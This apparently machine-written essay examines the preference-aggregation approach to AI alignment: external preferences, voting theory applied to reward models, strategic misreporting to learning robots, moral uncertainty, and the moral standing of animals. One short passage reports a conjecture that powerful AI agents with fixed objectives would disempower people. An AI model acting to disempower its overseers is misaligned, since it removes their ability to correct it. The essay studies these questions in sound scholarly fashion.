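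This rule excludes kindness as well as malice. If Robbie ignores Bob's concern for Alice, her well-being no longer counts one and a half times, and Alice and Bob get 5 units each. Ng also argues that social evaluation should ignore a person's concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, except for its effect on that person's own happiness. But if Russell adopted this rule, he would have to stop counting bystanders' dislike of severe inequality.

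External preferences can also affect the calculation indirectly. In an essay on racial preferences in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin discusses Sweatt, a black applicant whom the University of Texas Law School rejected in 1945 because state law admitted only whites. He imagines an unprejudiced admissions committee defending the policy on grounds of general welfare, arguing that law firms would lose business if they hired black lawyers and that alumni would give the school less money. The committee counts only economic losses, but those losses come from the prejudices of clients and donors. A robot that removed every hostile coefficient from people's utility functions would still predict the lost income and count it. To exclude prejudice completely, it would have to examine the causes of people's losses as well as their preferences.

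### Who sets the standard?

The main objection to excluding cruel preferences is that it requires a standard that does not come from the preferences themselves. Under preference autonomy, Alice's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her, so it is not obvious how a machine could reject one of them for being cruel. Harsanyi recognized part of this difficulty. He wrote in a footnote that the philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests but gave no clear formal criterion. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward.

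Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, proposes excluding some preferences from the calculation from the start, because counting a wish to degrade someone already shows that person disrespect. Philosophers usually protect victims with rights instead, which rule out certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin looks for reasons to exclude these preferences within people's own preferences. One justification is mutual restraint, in which each person gives up meddlesome preferences on condition that others do the same. Another is that a sadist can enjoy humiliating people only if they have more dignity than a dog, so his own desires imply that public policy should respect their dignity.

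Neither justification covers the hardest cases. In the earlier example, envious Alice gets 7.5 units if envy counts and 5 if it does not, while Bob has no envy to restrain, so she has no self-interested reason to agree to mutual restraint. The argument about dignity does not apply to a sadist who enjoys causing pain but has no interest in humiliating anyone. Goodin himself allows that we may eventually have to rely on ideals that do not come from people's preferences.

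A better reply is that cruel and envious preferences should be excluded because of equal concern, the same principle that supports weighing everyone's preferences equally. Equal concern means taking each person's interests equally seriously. In Dworkin's example, one child is dying of a disease that makes the other merely uncomfortable, and a parent who tossed a coin for the last dose of medicine would not be showing them equal concern. A machine that gives Bob's interests less weight because Alice wants him to suffer does not take his interests as seriously as hers. Alice's preferences can still determine what is good for her even if the machine ignores her wish for Bob to suffer when deciding how to treat him.

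Dworkin also thought that utilitarians contradict themselves if they count preferences that deny people equal standing. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions this, using the example of a Nazi who wants society to adopt the Nazi theory of justice. If that preference prevailed, society would adopt the theory on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's claim that the theory is true in its own right. Utilitarians may therefore be able to count the preference without contradicting themselves. But someone who accepts equal concern can still object to what the Nazis would do to their victims.

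However, equal concern applies to kind preferences as well as cruel ones. It gives Robbie a reason not to favor Alice just because Bob is kind. Designers who follow Harsanyi would exclude only hostile preferences and leave selfish Alice with 6 units. Designers who follow Dworkin would give her and Bob 5 each, and Bob could then give away as much of his share as he liked. Both groups would have to amend Russell's first principle, because the machine would no longer aim to realize all of people's actual preferences.

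## Can preference aggregation stand in for politics, law and social norms?

Suppose the 100 residents of a town vote on whether to build a library or a swimming pool, and the library wins by 51 votes to 49. Each library supporter would gain 1 unit of utility from the library, and each pool supporter would gain 2 from the pool. A machine that maximizes total utility would build the pool, because the pool yields 98 units and the library 51. The machine uses the vote as evidence of what the residents prefer, although they meant it to decide what gets built.

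Russell thinks elections are poor evidence of what people want. In *Human Compatible*, he complains that each voter sends the government about one byte of information every few years. At the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in 2020, he discussed the book with three critics: Allan Dafoe, who directed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI; Rob Reich, a political scientist who directed Stanford's center for ethics in society; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who worked on cyber policy at Stanford. Russell argued at the meeting for machines that consult people instead of acting on fixed objectives.

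Elections and courts also consult people, but they give someone the authority to decide and the losers ways to challenge the decision. Supporters of the pool can campaign again, sue or vote out the council. They could not easily check or contest a machine's estimate of everyone's utilities.

Russell could reply that people care how their town makes decisions. If overriding the vote would leave each of the 100 residents worse off by more than 0.47, the machine will build the library. But the machine would then follow the vote only when residents mind enough about its being overridden. It could ignore votes on matters that few residents follow, which a council is not free to do.

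### What a contract leaves out

Law and custom also fill gaps in the instructions people give. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts are always incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort and courts cannot verify every fact. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Designers of reward functions face the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard errors in those functions as routine and largely unavoidable.

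Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because it is rewarded only for carrying boxes. A human worker with an equally narrow contract would walk around the vase, because she knows that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, and that a court would read an obligation to take care into her contract.

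A general rule against breaking things would not be enough. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred and think that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines to predict what a community would condemn in each situation, and to count that condemnation against an action.

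The program can accommodate much of this. A robot that is uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to ask about the vase, and Russell includes social structures in the behavior that machines should learn from. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think learning norms is a separate research task, because norms emerge from many people interacting and cannot be reduced to what each of them prefers. They add that some preferences form because people predict how others will react.

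Driving is a simple case in which people's preferences alone do not determine what a robot should do. Most drivers want everyone to keep to the same side of the road but don't care which side. A robot that satisfies preferences would still choose the correct side, but only because it also knows the local custom.

So far, a norm is just one more fact that Russell's machine would need to know. The two approaches differ when the machine calculates that breaking a norm would satisfy more preferences. It is not obvious that the machine should follow the norm in that case. A machine that followed the norms of Texas in 1945 would have turned Sweatt away from the law school, and predicting what a community will punish does not show that the community is right.

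### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?*, by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), distinguishes the problem of direct alignment, getting an AI system to do what its operator wants, from that of social alignment, which concerns the system's effects on everyone else. A machine like Russell's loyal AI solves the first problem but can make the second worse, because it may harm people who had no part in the decision. Economists call such harms negative externalities.

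Suppose Harriet's drone can deliver her shopping at two in the morning. The delivery is worth $8 to her, but the noise costs each of 20 neighbors $1. A drone that serves only Harriet will fly, although the flight causes a net loss of $12. Better engineering will not help, because the drone is already doing what she wants.

A drone that added up everyone's utilities would stay at home, but it would have to estimate how much each neighbor minds the noise. The town could instead charge $20 for every night flight. Harriet's drone would then wait until morning unless it were bringing medicine worth $100 to her. A ban on night flights would be easier to enforce but would also stop the medicine, unless the town made an exception.

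The charge solves the problem without making the drone impartial. The town still has to aggregate preferences, because it sets the price by adding up the neighbors' losses. The charge also favors people with money, who can more easily pay to make noise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that even a perfect market gives little weight to people who start with little. And the charge works only if the drone cannot evade it, which is the difficulty Russell raised about fining the owners of loyal machines.

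### Arrow's theorem and the voting rule inside a chatbot

Towns can at least put a price on noise. For many decisions, people can only say which options they like better, and in 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining such rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, give the conditions. For three or more options, the method should:

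- work whatever rankings people have
- produce a complete and consistent group ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C
- rank A above B if everyone does
- rank A against B using only people's rankings of those two, whatever they think of other options

The only methods that satisfy all four are dictatorships, in which the group ranking follows one person's strict preferences whatever the others want.

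The theorem does not apply to a machine that can measure and compare the strength of people's preferences, which is what Russell hopes for. It does apply to methods that rely on rankings. Conitzer and colleagues explain that designers who want to avoid dictatorship and similar concentrations of power usually have to give up the fourth condition. Many voting rules do this, and they can produce different winners from the same votes. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

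| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method discards the narrowest result, A over B, and B wins.

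Chatbot developers already use one of these rules, often without choosing it. The program that learns to predict raters' judgments gives each answer a score r and models the probability that a rater prefers y to z as 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the program ranks answers by their Borda scores. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score. If A, B and C were three answers that raters compared equally often, the chatbot would learn to favor C.

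The Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of B that every voter ranks just below B. With four options, and three points for a first place, B now scores 47, C 35 and A 32. B overtakes C, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular danger with language models, which produce many versions of the same answer, because the scores can then depend on how often the model happened to repeat each answer.

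Some developers first reduce the ratings for each pair of answers to the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this amounts to ranking answers by how many pairwise contests they win. In the original example, each of the three options wins one contest, so they all tie.

### Why people might mislead the machine

These methods assume that people report their preferences honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that under any non-dictatorial voting rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners, someone will sometimes get a better result by misreporting. Gibbard later showed that adding chance to the rule helps very little.

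Suppose a robot will cook one dish for Alice, Bob and Carol. Each of them names a dish, and the robot makes the most popular one, choosing at random if there is a tie. Bob names pasta and Carol names soup. Alice values curry at 0.6, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0. If she honestly names curry, each dish has a one-third chance and her expected utility is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. If she names pasta, pasta wins and her utility is 0.4. She therefore does better by lying, which gives the robot false information about her preferences.

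People still have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences when a robot learns by watching what they do. Suppose a robot sets a shared thermostat to the average of the temperatures that Alice and Bob choose when alone. If Bob chooses 18°C, Alice can get the 24°C she wants by choosing 30°C. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can exploit a standard method of learning from demonstrations in much the same way, and that a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading demonstration.

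Their remedy is to make people live with the choices they demonstrate. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each make their own lunch, and the robot then cooks everyone the dish it saw most often for dinner. If Alice makes curry, she gets a utility of 0.6 from lunch and expects 0.33 from dinner, for a total of 0.93. If she makes pasta to mislead the robot, she gets 0.4 from each meal, for a total of 0.8, so she is better off being honest.

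More generally, let her favorite dish be worth a and her second choice b, with all three values adding up to 1. If she only has to name a dish, she may gain by lying whenever b is above ⅓. If she also has to eat the lunch, she gains only when 2b is above a + ⅓. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that having to eat the lunch reduces the share of possible preferences that reward lying from one-third to one-ninth.

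They apply the same idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. They argue that if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, few users would have risked the consequences of writing such things.

The remedy works less well when the machine's later actions matter much more than the demonstration. Suppose Alice values curry at 0.52, pasta at 0.48 and soup at 0. Lying gains her about 0.15 at dinner and loses her only 0.04 at each lunch, so the robot would have to watch four lunches before honesty became her better choice. If it were going to repeat the winning dish every night for a year, it would have to watch more than 1,300 lunches. For a decision like Russell's plan to halt climate change, people cannot try out each option beforehand.

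Even when people honestly choose their favorites, a robot may also learn too little about their other preferences. Suppose Alice values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out each person's choice only the first time they make it, which encourages them to choose their next favorite afterward. This reveals their rankings but not how strongly they prefer one option to the next, so the robot can still fail to pick the option with the highest total. They describe the problems they study as fairly simple and the general problem of manipulation as open.

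### How the program has responded

The 2024 paper goes further than *Human Compatible* in treating how to combine preferences as a question for institutions. Conitzer and colleagues ask who should provide feedback, in what form, and by what rule developers should combine it. They suggest choosing raters who represent the affected population, as organizers do for a citizens' assembly, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. On a controversial question, a machine could also vary its answers or list the few that best represent what people think, instead of giving everyone the winning answer.

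They expect such methods to be fairer, to catch mistakes that a narrow group would miss and to win wider support. These expectations are reasonable, but the paper sets out a research agenda and does not test them. It also doesn't commit Russell to adding up utilities. A voting rule chosen because people will accept it as fair has a different justification from the one Harsanyi's theorem offers, and choosing it for that reason gives some weight to the political scientist's point that a decision needs authority as well as accuracy.

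### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the fourth preferentist thesis, that a machine serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They argue in part that the preferences developers collect may answer the wrong question. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but this does not show that developers should build one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. If most raters fail to recognize an antisemitic trope, counting all raters equally will produce a system that repeats it, so developers might give more weight to the people a remark would harm.

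They also doubt that anyone will build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially. Companies answer to investors and governments, and a single system that planned for everybody would concentrate enormous power. Russell's Somalia problem supports this doubt, since he too thinks nobody would buy a fully impartial robot. Planning for everyone would also require impossible amounts of computation, whereas a machine can follow a limited set of norms with far less.

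Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want many AI systems, each following norms for its role that the people it affects could agree on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others. Philosophers call this approach contractualism because it bases moral rules on what people could agree to.

People often fail to agree, but this matters less when a system has little effect on outsiders, because each group can then run its own system. For systems like Harriet's drone, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also suggest that machines could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea for machines with limited time. Working out a full agreement for every decision would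 be too slow, so a machine should approximate one with quicker methods.

A predicted agreement is easier to get than a real one, but it has less authority. If a machine told people who wanted a swimming pool that they would have agreed to a library after enough discussion, they could fairly object that nobody had consulted them.

Edelman and colleagues add that institutions, as well as machines, need to be aligned. A user's wish to connect with friends becomes a daily user count for the platform, then advertising sales, then quarterly revenue, and each step loses more of what the user wanted. They also argue that preference rankings omit people's reasons, and that this matters in public debate. One group may defend free speech because it helps people discover the truth, while another wants limits to protect human dignity. A ranking records only that the groups disagree, so a machine that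 relied on it could propose a compromise but could not judge whether either group's argument was good.

### Does agreement also start from preferences?

Defenders of the program can object that people agree to rules because they prefer the results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that the copyright veto could be "a policy that everyone would reflectively prefer". If so, a machine that knew people's preferences about complete futures might choose the same veto without negotiation.

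Bargaining depends on power as well as preferences. Suppose two companies can produce 20 units of value by sharing a system. Alone, the larger would produce 10 and the smaller 2. If they split the gain of 8 equally, the larger gets 14 and the smaller 6. Both benefit, but the agreement preserves the larger company's initial advantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that the starting position must be fair, or that the rules must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, a test they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

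Agreement and aggregation can give different results even when both start from preferences. In the earlier example of 30,000 strangers who mildly disapproved of a couple's relationship, the strangers prevailed because there were so many of them. If the rule required everyone's consent, the couple could refuse. But the strangers could also refuse a rule that left the couple alone, and a unanimity requirement gives no way to decide which refusal counts. Scanlon's test favors the couple because they have far more at stake than any single stranger, but applying it requires a judgment about what is reasonable that does not come from anyone's preferences. Legislatures and courts make such judgments now, and people can vote against the legislators and appeal the courts' decisions.

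## Is uncertainty about preferences the same as moral uncertainty?

Russell's second principle makes a machine uncertain about what people want, but not about whether giving it to them is right. Philosophers call the second kind of doubt moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the money would achieve and still not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

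For Russell, a preference is a fact about a person, such as whether they would like durian. In *Human Compatible*, he says that before Harriet has tasted the fruit, a robot might discover from her genes that she is disposed to hate it. Such evidence would not help Alice decide what is right. She can only consider arguments, test them against her intuitions about particular cases, and learn what other thoughtful people have concluded. People's behavior is poor evidence of what is right, since many societies accepted slavery for centuries.

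A machine could in principle learn what Harriet prefers by observing her enough, although Russell says in the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty* that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. It is much less clear what would settle a moral question. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill says that even after very long deliberation, people will probably still divide their confidence among several moral views.

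### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should handle moral uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about facts. Let Wᵢ(A) be the choiceworthiness of option A on theory i, meaning the strength of the reasons to choose A if that theory is true. Let Cᵢ be the person's credence in the theory, or how likely they think it is to be true. If the theories' numbers are on a common scale, the person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

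EC(A) = C₁W₁(A) + C₂W₂(A) + … + CₙWₙ(A)

In their main example, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Anne would gain 50 units of welfare from the whole vial, and Charlotte would gain 100. If Susan splits it, each gains 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

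| Option | If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | If it counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan should split the vial, although she is certain that this is not the best option on either theory. Splitting it has the highest score when her credence that Charlotte's welfare counts fully is between about 2 and 96 percent.

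Under one rival rule, called My Favorite Theory, people should follow the theory they think most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Tracy has a credence of 2 percent in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 slightly different theories that give priority to the worse off. Utilitarianism is her favorite theory, so she must follow it even when she is 98 percent sure that it gives the wrong answer. Under another rule, My Favorite Option, people should choose the act most likely to be permissible, which avoids this problem. But then Susan could never split the vial, because she knows that splitting it is slightly wrong. Neither rule takes into account how much is at stake on each theory.

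### The widow's garden

A machine can know exactly what everyone wants and still face moral uncertainty. Suppose a widow left her garden to a town after the council promised never to build on it. She has since died, and all 100 residents now want a parking lot there, worth 1 unit to each. None of them cares about the promise. A robot that serves the preferences of people now alive will pave the garden, because that yields 100 units and leaving it alone yields 0. It has no reason to ask first, since it already knows what they would say.

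Now suppose a morally uncertain robot is 80 percent confident that only the preferences of living people matter. It assigns the other 20 percent to a theory on which promises to the dead are binding and breaking this one is a wrong of 600 units. The expected choiceworthiness of paving is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (100 − 600) = −20, so the robot leaves the garden alone.

The machine might also ask the residents whether they think paving would be right, rather than whether they want it. If their answer is correct with probability r, whichever theory is true, following it has an expected value of 0.8 × 100r − 0.2 × 500(1 − r) = 180r − 100. That is better than leaving the garden alone only if r is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. In the off-switch game, people can correct the machine because they know their own preferences. They don't have the same authority about morality, so a machine that considered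 their moral judgment unreliable would have little reason to defer to it.

### Comparing stakes across theories

The robot's decision depends on the figure of 600. If breaking the promise were a wrong of only 300, paving would score 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200) = 40, and the robot would go ahead. But it is hard to see how anyone could compare how bad a broken promise is on one theory with how good a convenient parking lot is on another.

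MacAskill calls this problem "formally isomorphic" to comparing the strength of different people's preferences. In the formula for expected choiceworthiness, theories replace the people in Harsanyi's sum, and credences replace the people's weights. Multiplying one theory's numbers by 1,000 gives it 1,000 times the influence, just as it would for one person's utilities. Theories may be even harder to compare, because there are no smiles or brain activity to use as evidence. The reasons for compromising also differ. People with conflicting preferences can all have a fair claim to consideration, but a false moral theory has no such claim, and a person gives it weight only because it might be true.

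Intuition sometimes gives a rough answer. Singer argues that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as letting a child drown. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that saving a child's life through charity costs about $3,200, and consider someone who is unsure of Singer's argument. They think it would be wrong to refuse to pay that much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. So if Singer is right, keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as giving it away would be if he is wrong. Giving is then the better choice even for someone with only 10 percent credence in his view.

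Other theories rank acts without assigning them numbers. Kant ranked murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. For such theories, they recommend the Borda count, with each theory's ranking weighted by the credence given to that theory.

### Should machines be morally uncertain?

In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill describes the "actual alignment problem" as working out what is right. He distinguishes this from making a machine do what its user wants and from making it serve a whole society's preferences. He worries that many people confuse what people want with what we ought to do. He says a society that made this mistake a few hundred years ago would have asked only what white men wanted.

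Russell's machine would have counted everyone's preferences, so it would not have repeated that mistake. A better example, from MacAskill, is the difference between satisfying preferences and producing good experiences. Today the two goals usually lead to similar actions, because people generally want what improves their experience. A civilization with almost unlimited technology might arrange the universe very differently depending on which goal it chose.

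He does not conclude that machines should calculate expected choiceworthiness and then reshape the world. He thinks it would be reckless to tell even a very capable AI to work out what is right and do it. He would prefer a "long reflection", perhaps lasting a million years, in which AI systems offer arguments and people make the moral judgments, at least at first. He thinks this is very unlikely to happen in such an orderly way.

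Russell has doubts about moral uncertainty as a solution. In *Human Compatible*, he questions whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories, and he thinks people need to resolve the most important cases before machines decide them. He and MacAskill largely agree on the second point.

MacAskill and colleagues reply to the first with an example from mathematics. The 1,000th digit of π either is or is not a 7, yet someone who has not worked it out can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is. So people can have sensible degrees of belief about matters that don't depend on chance. But the 10 percent has a clear basis, because there are ten possible digits and each seems to turn up equally often. Nothing comparable supports the robot's 20 percent for promises to the dead, and if its designer had chosen 10 percent instead, it would pave the garden.

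Their other argument is more persuasive. Suppose someone believes it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but is unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally. It would be strange if she had to work out which doubt she had before deciding how cautious to be. A machine built on Russell's principles would have to treat the two doubts differently, because it can be uncertain only about facts.

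### From impossible rankings to uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argues that machines making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. He starts from theorems in population ethics, including several about the Repugnant Conclusion, an unwelcome result of adding up well-being across populations of different sizes. Each theorem shows that principles that seem hard to reject together rank outcomes in a circle. For example, they might require outcome A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, which no consistent ranking can satisfy.

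Learning from people does not remove the problem. People share the conflicting intuitions, so their answers to a series of comparisons can also be circular. A machine that turns those answers into a complete ranking must violate at least one of the principles.

Eckersley therefore proposes objectives that leave some comparisons undecided. At least two of the three comparisons among A, B and C must be undecided, because if A is definitely better than B, and B than C, then A is definitely better than C, and the machine cannot treat that comparison as open.

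Alternatively, the machine could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the three requirements, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1. At least one requirement therefore has a probability of ⅓ or more of being violated. For a circle of k steps, that probability is at least 1/k.

These probabilities make a practical difference only if the machine does not average over them. If it assigned utilities to the outcomes under each ranking and maximized the expected total, it would have a complete ranking again. Eckersley suggests that it could act only when one option's probability of being best exceeds the others' by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This is a sensible precaution, but the supervisors may be just as unsure which option is best.

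Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only to people who threaten a wide range of those objectives. Neither claim has been proved, and the exception is large because people would be in the way of every version of an AI's goal if it were unsure only about the color of the paperclips it should make.

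### Agents trained under moral uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple agents to act on more than one moral theory. They used grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. Their utilitarian theory counted every harm, while their deontological theory counted only harms the agent caused. They note that moral uncertainty resembles uncertainty about a reward function, except that the theories' rewards may have no common scale.

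In their first method, Nash voting, a separate subagent represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes, weighted by the theory's credence. With only one decision to make, each subagent spent its whole budget on its favorite option, so the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track.

Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In a harder version, the agent could do nothing, push a large man into the trolley's path, or divert it toward two people. Utilitarianism favored pushing the man and deontology favored doing nothing, but diverting the trolley was acceptable to both. Apart from minor glitches, the agent never diverted the trolley.

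Their other method, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary, so that a theory gains nothing from having larger numbers. With this method, the agent's choices depended on the stakes, and it chose the compromise when the credences were close. But adding an option that neither theory favored could change the result. In one test, the added option was to trigger a "doomsday" event, which scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology.

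A simplified calculation shows why this mattered. Suppose ten people are on the track and the agent faces no other decision. Without the doomsday option, it diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. Adding the option makes the utilitarian scores vary so much that the difference between one victim and ten is small by comparison, and the required credence rises to about 77 percent.

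These experiments show that an agent can balance conflicting theories, and that each way of doing so has a drawback. They provide little evidence about whether moral uncertainty makes a machine safer. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores themselves, and the agents could not revise their credences or ask anyone for guidance.

A more recent paper, *Accounting for Context* (2026), lets the situation influence an agent's credences in utilitarianism and deontology. If a credence is the probability that a theory is true, it is odd for it to change with the situation, so these numbers may work better as weights on different moral considerations. The paper also discusses "fanatical" outcomes, in which a theory with a low credence has an outsized effect. In the garden example, a theory with a credence of 1 percent could determine the choice if it counted paving as a wrong of a million units.

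*MET* (2026), a paper on moral reasoning in several languages, asks a language model to select suitable methods for each situation. Its options for handling moral uncertainty include committing to one theory, maximizing expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. These rules can lead to different actions, as the trolley experiments suggest, so selecting one is itself a moral decision.

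### Do people prefer what is right?

Russell could try to treat moral uncertainty as part of uncertainty about preferences. Many people want to do what is right, even when they don't know what that is. A machine that serves them would then have to consider which moral theory is true, just as a machine that serves someone who wants to be healthy has to consider which foods are good for them.

Suppose each resident of the town would gain 1 unit from the parking lot but would lose m units if paving the garden were wrong. With a 20 percent chance that it is wrong, the total expected utility of paving is 100 × (1 − 0.2m). If m is 6, this is −20, the same score the morally uncertain robot gave paving. Russell's robot would leave the garden alone without any change to the first principle.

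However, it would do so only because the residents care about doing right. If m is below 5, it will pave the garden, even though people who do not care whether they are acting wrongly are the ones whose preferences most need checking. The proposal also moves moral uncertainty into people's preferences without removing it, because the robot still needs a probability that paving is wrong, and the residents' behavior cannot supply one.

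Some philosophers also think that good people care about keeping promises and helping those in need, rather than about rightness as such. On their view, it would be a kind of fetishism to care only about doing whatever turns out to be right. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a conscientious person cares about both, since someone who becomes convinced that an act is wrong should start to care about whatever makes it wrong. That is plausible as an ideal, but a machine would have to investigate empirically whether actual people have a preference for doing what is right as such, and how strong it is.

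Moral anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes, can object that this discussion is about something that does not exist. In comments on *Review and Summary of Moral Uncertainty*, a forum post about the book, one reader complains that moral uncertainty seems to require a "further fact" about which theory is right, beyond a person's own moral beliefs. If there is no such fact, a machine that knew everything about people's attitudes would have no moral uncertainty left.

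Another reader replies that moral uncertainty does not assume realism, because a person can give some credence to the view that there are no moral facts. The first reader answers that the realist theories would still determine every decision. MacAskill accepts this. He gives error theory, on which nothing is right or wrong, a credence of about 50 percent, but thinks people can ignore it when deciding what to do, because if it is true, no choice is a mistake.

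This argument does not work against subjectivism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on what they want, or would want after ideal reflection. Subjectivists think some choices are mistakes, so their view keeps its weight in the calculation. It is also the form of anti-realism closest to Russell's program. On the ideal-reflection version, moral uncertainty becomes uncertainty about what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

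Even then, knowing people's current preferences, which Russell's machine serves, would not settle every moral question. The residents want a parking lot now, but after long reflection they might decide to honor the promise. A subjectivist of this kind would therefore have a reason to tell the robot to wait, even though it already knows what everyone currently wants.

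## What happens to animals, future people and others who cannot state preferences?

A hen, a newborn baby and a person who will live in 2300 all have something at stake in what machines do, but none of them can tell a machine what future they would prefer. Designers have to decide whether to count them before the machine starts learning. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any machine that combines many views into three decisions:

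- **Standing:** whose views or interests count
- **Measurement:** how the machine finds out what they are
- **Aggregation:** how it combines them

Russell counts the preferences of humans, infers them from their behavior and usually adds them up. Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the machine, because a machine that asks others whose preferences should count must first know whom to ask. Women in the United States got the vote only when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, a machine that asked humans whether animals should count would already have excluded animals from that decision.

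### Animals and human concern

Under Russell's first principle, animals count only to the extent that people care about them. In *Human Compatible*, he argues that going further would mean building machines that give animals more weight than people give them, which he calls "a difficult position to sustain". He also thinks much of the harm people do to animals comes from short-sighted decisions that hurt people too, so machines that plan further ahead would treat animals better. If people come to care more about animals, the machines will adapt.

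Machines could learn a good deal about animals' preferences from their behavior if designers wanted them to, so the limit to humans does not follow from how the machines learn. Although hens cannot state their preferences, animal welfare researchers have measured how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest.

In *AI Ethics* (2022), Singer and the researcher Tse Yip Fai argue that the field has neglected AI's effects on animals. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) reports that their examples include how self-driving cars respond to animals on the road and what AI does in factory farms. Singer and Tse also reject the assumption, made by some researchers who train machines on human conduct, that most human behavior is ethical. They think this is false of how people treat animals. Russell's machines would not copy that behavior, but this would not protect hens if people want cheap eggs.

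Suppose a robot manages a farm with 1,000 hens. Keeping them in cages gives egg buyers 100 more units of utility in total and reduces each hen's well-being by 1 unit. Suppose also that people's combined concern for hens gives each unit of a hen's well-being a weight of 0.05.

| How the hens count | Gain to buyers | Weighted loss to hens | Net value of cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through human concern (0.05) | 100 | 50 | +50 |
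| Directly, at a fifth of a human's weight | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Directly, at full weight | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The robot uses cages if the hens count only through human concern. It opens them if it gives the hens any direct weight above 0.1. (Russell points out in a note that giving animals direct weights equal to people's concern for them would change nothing.)

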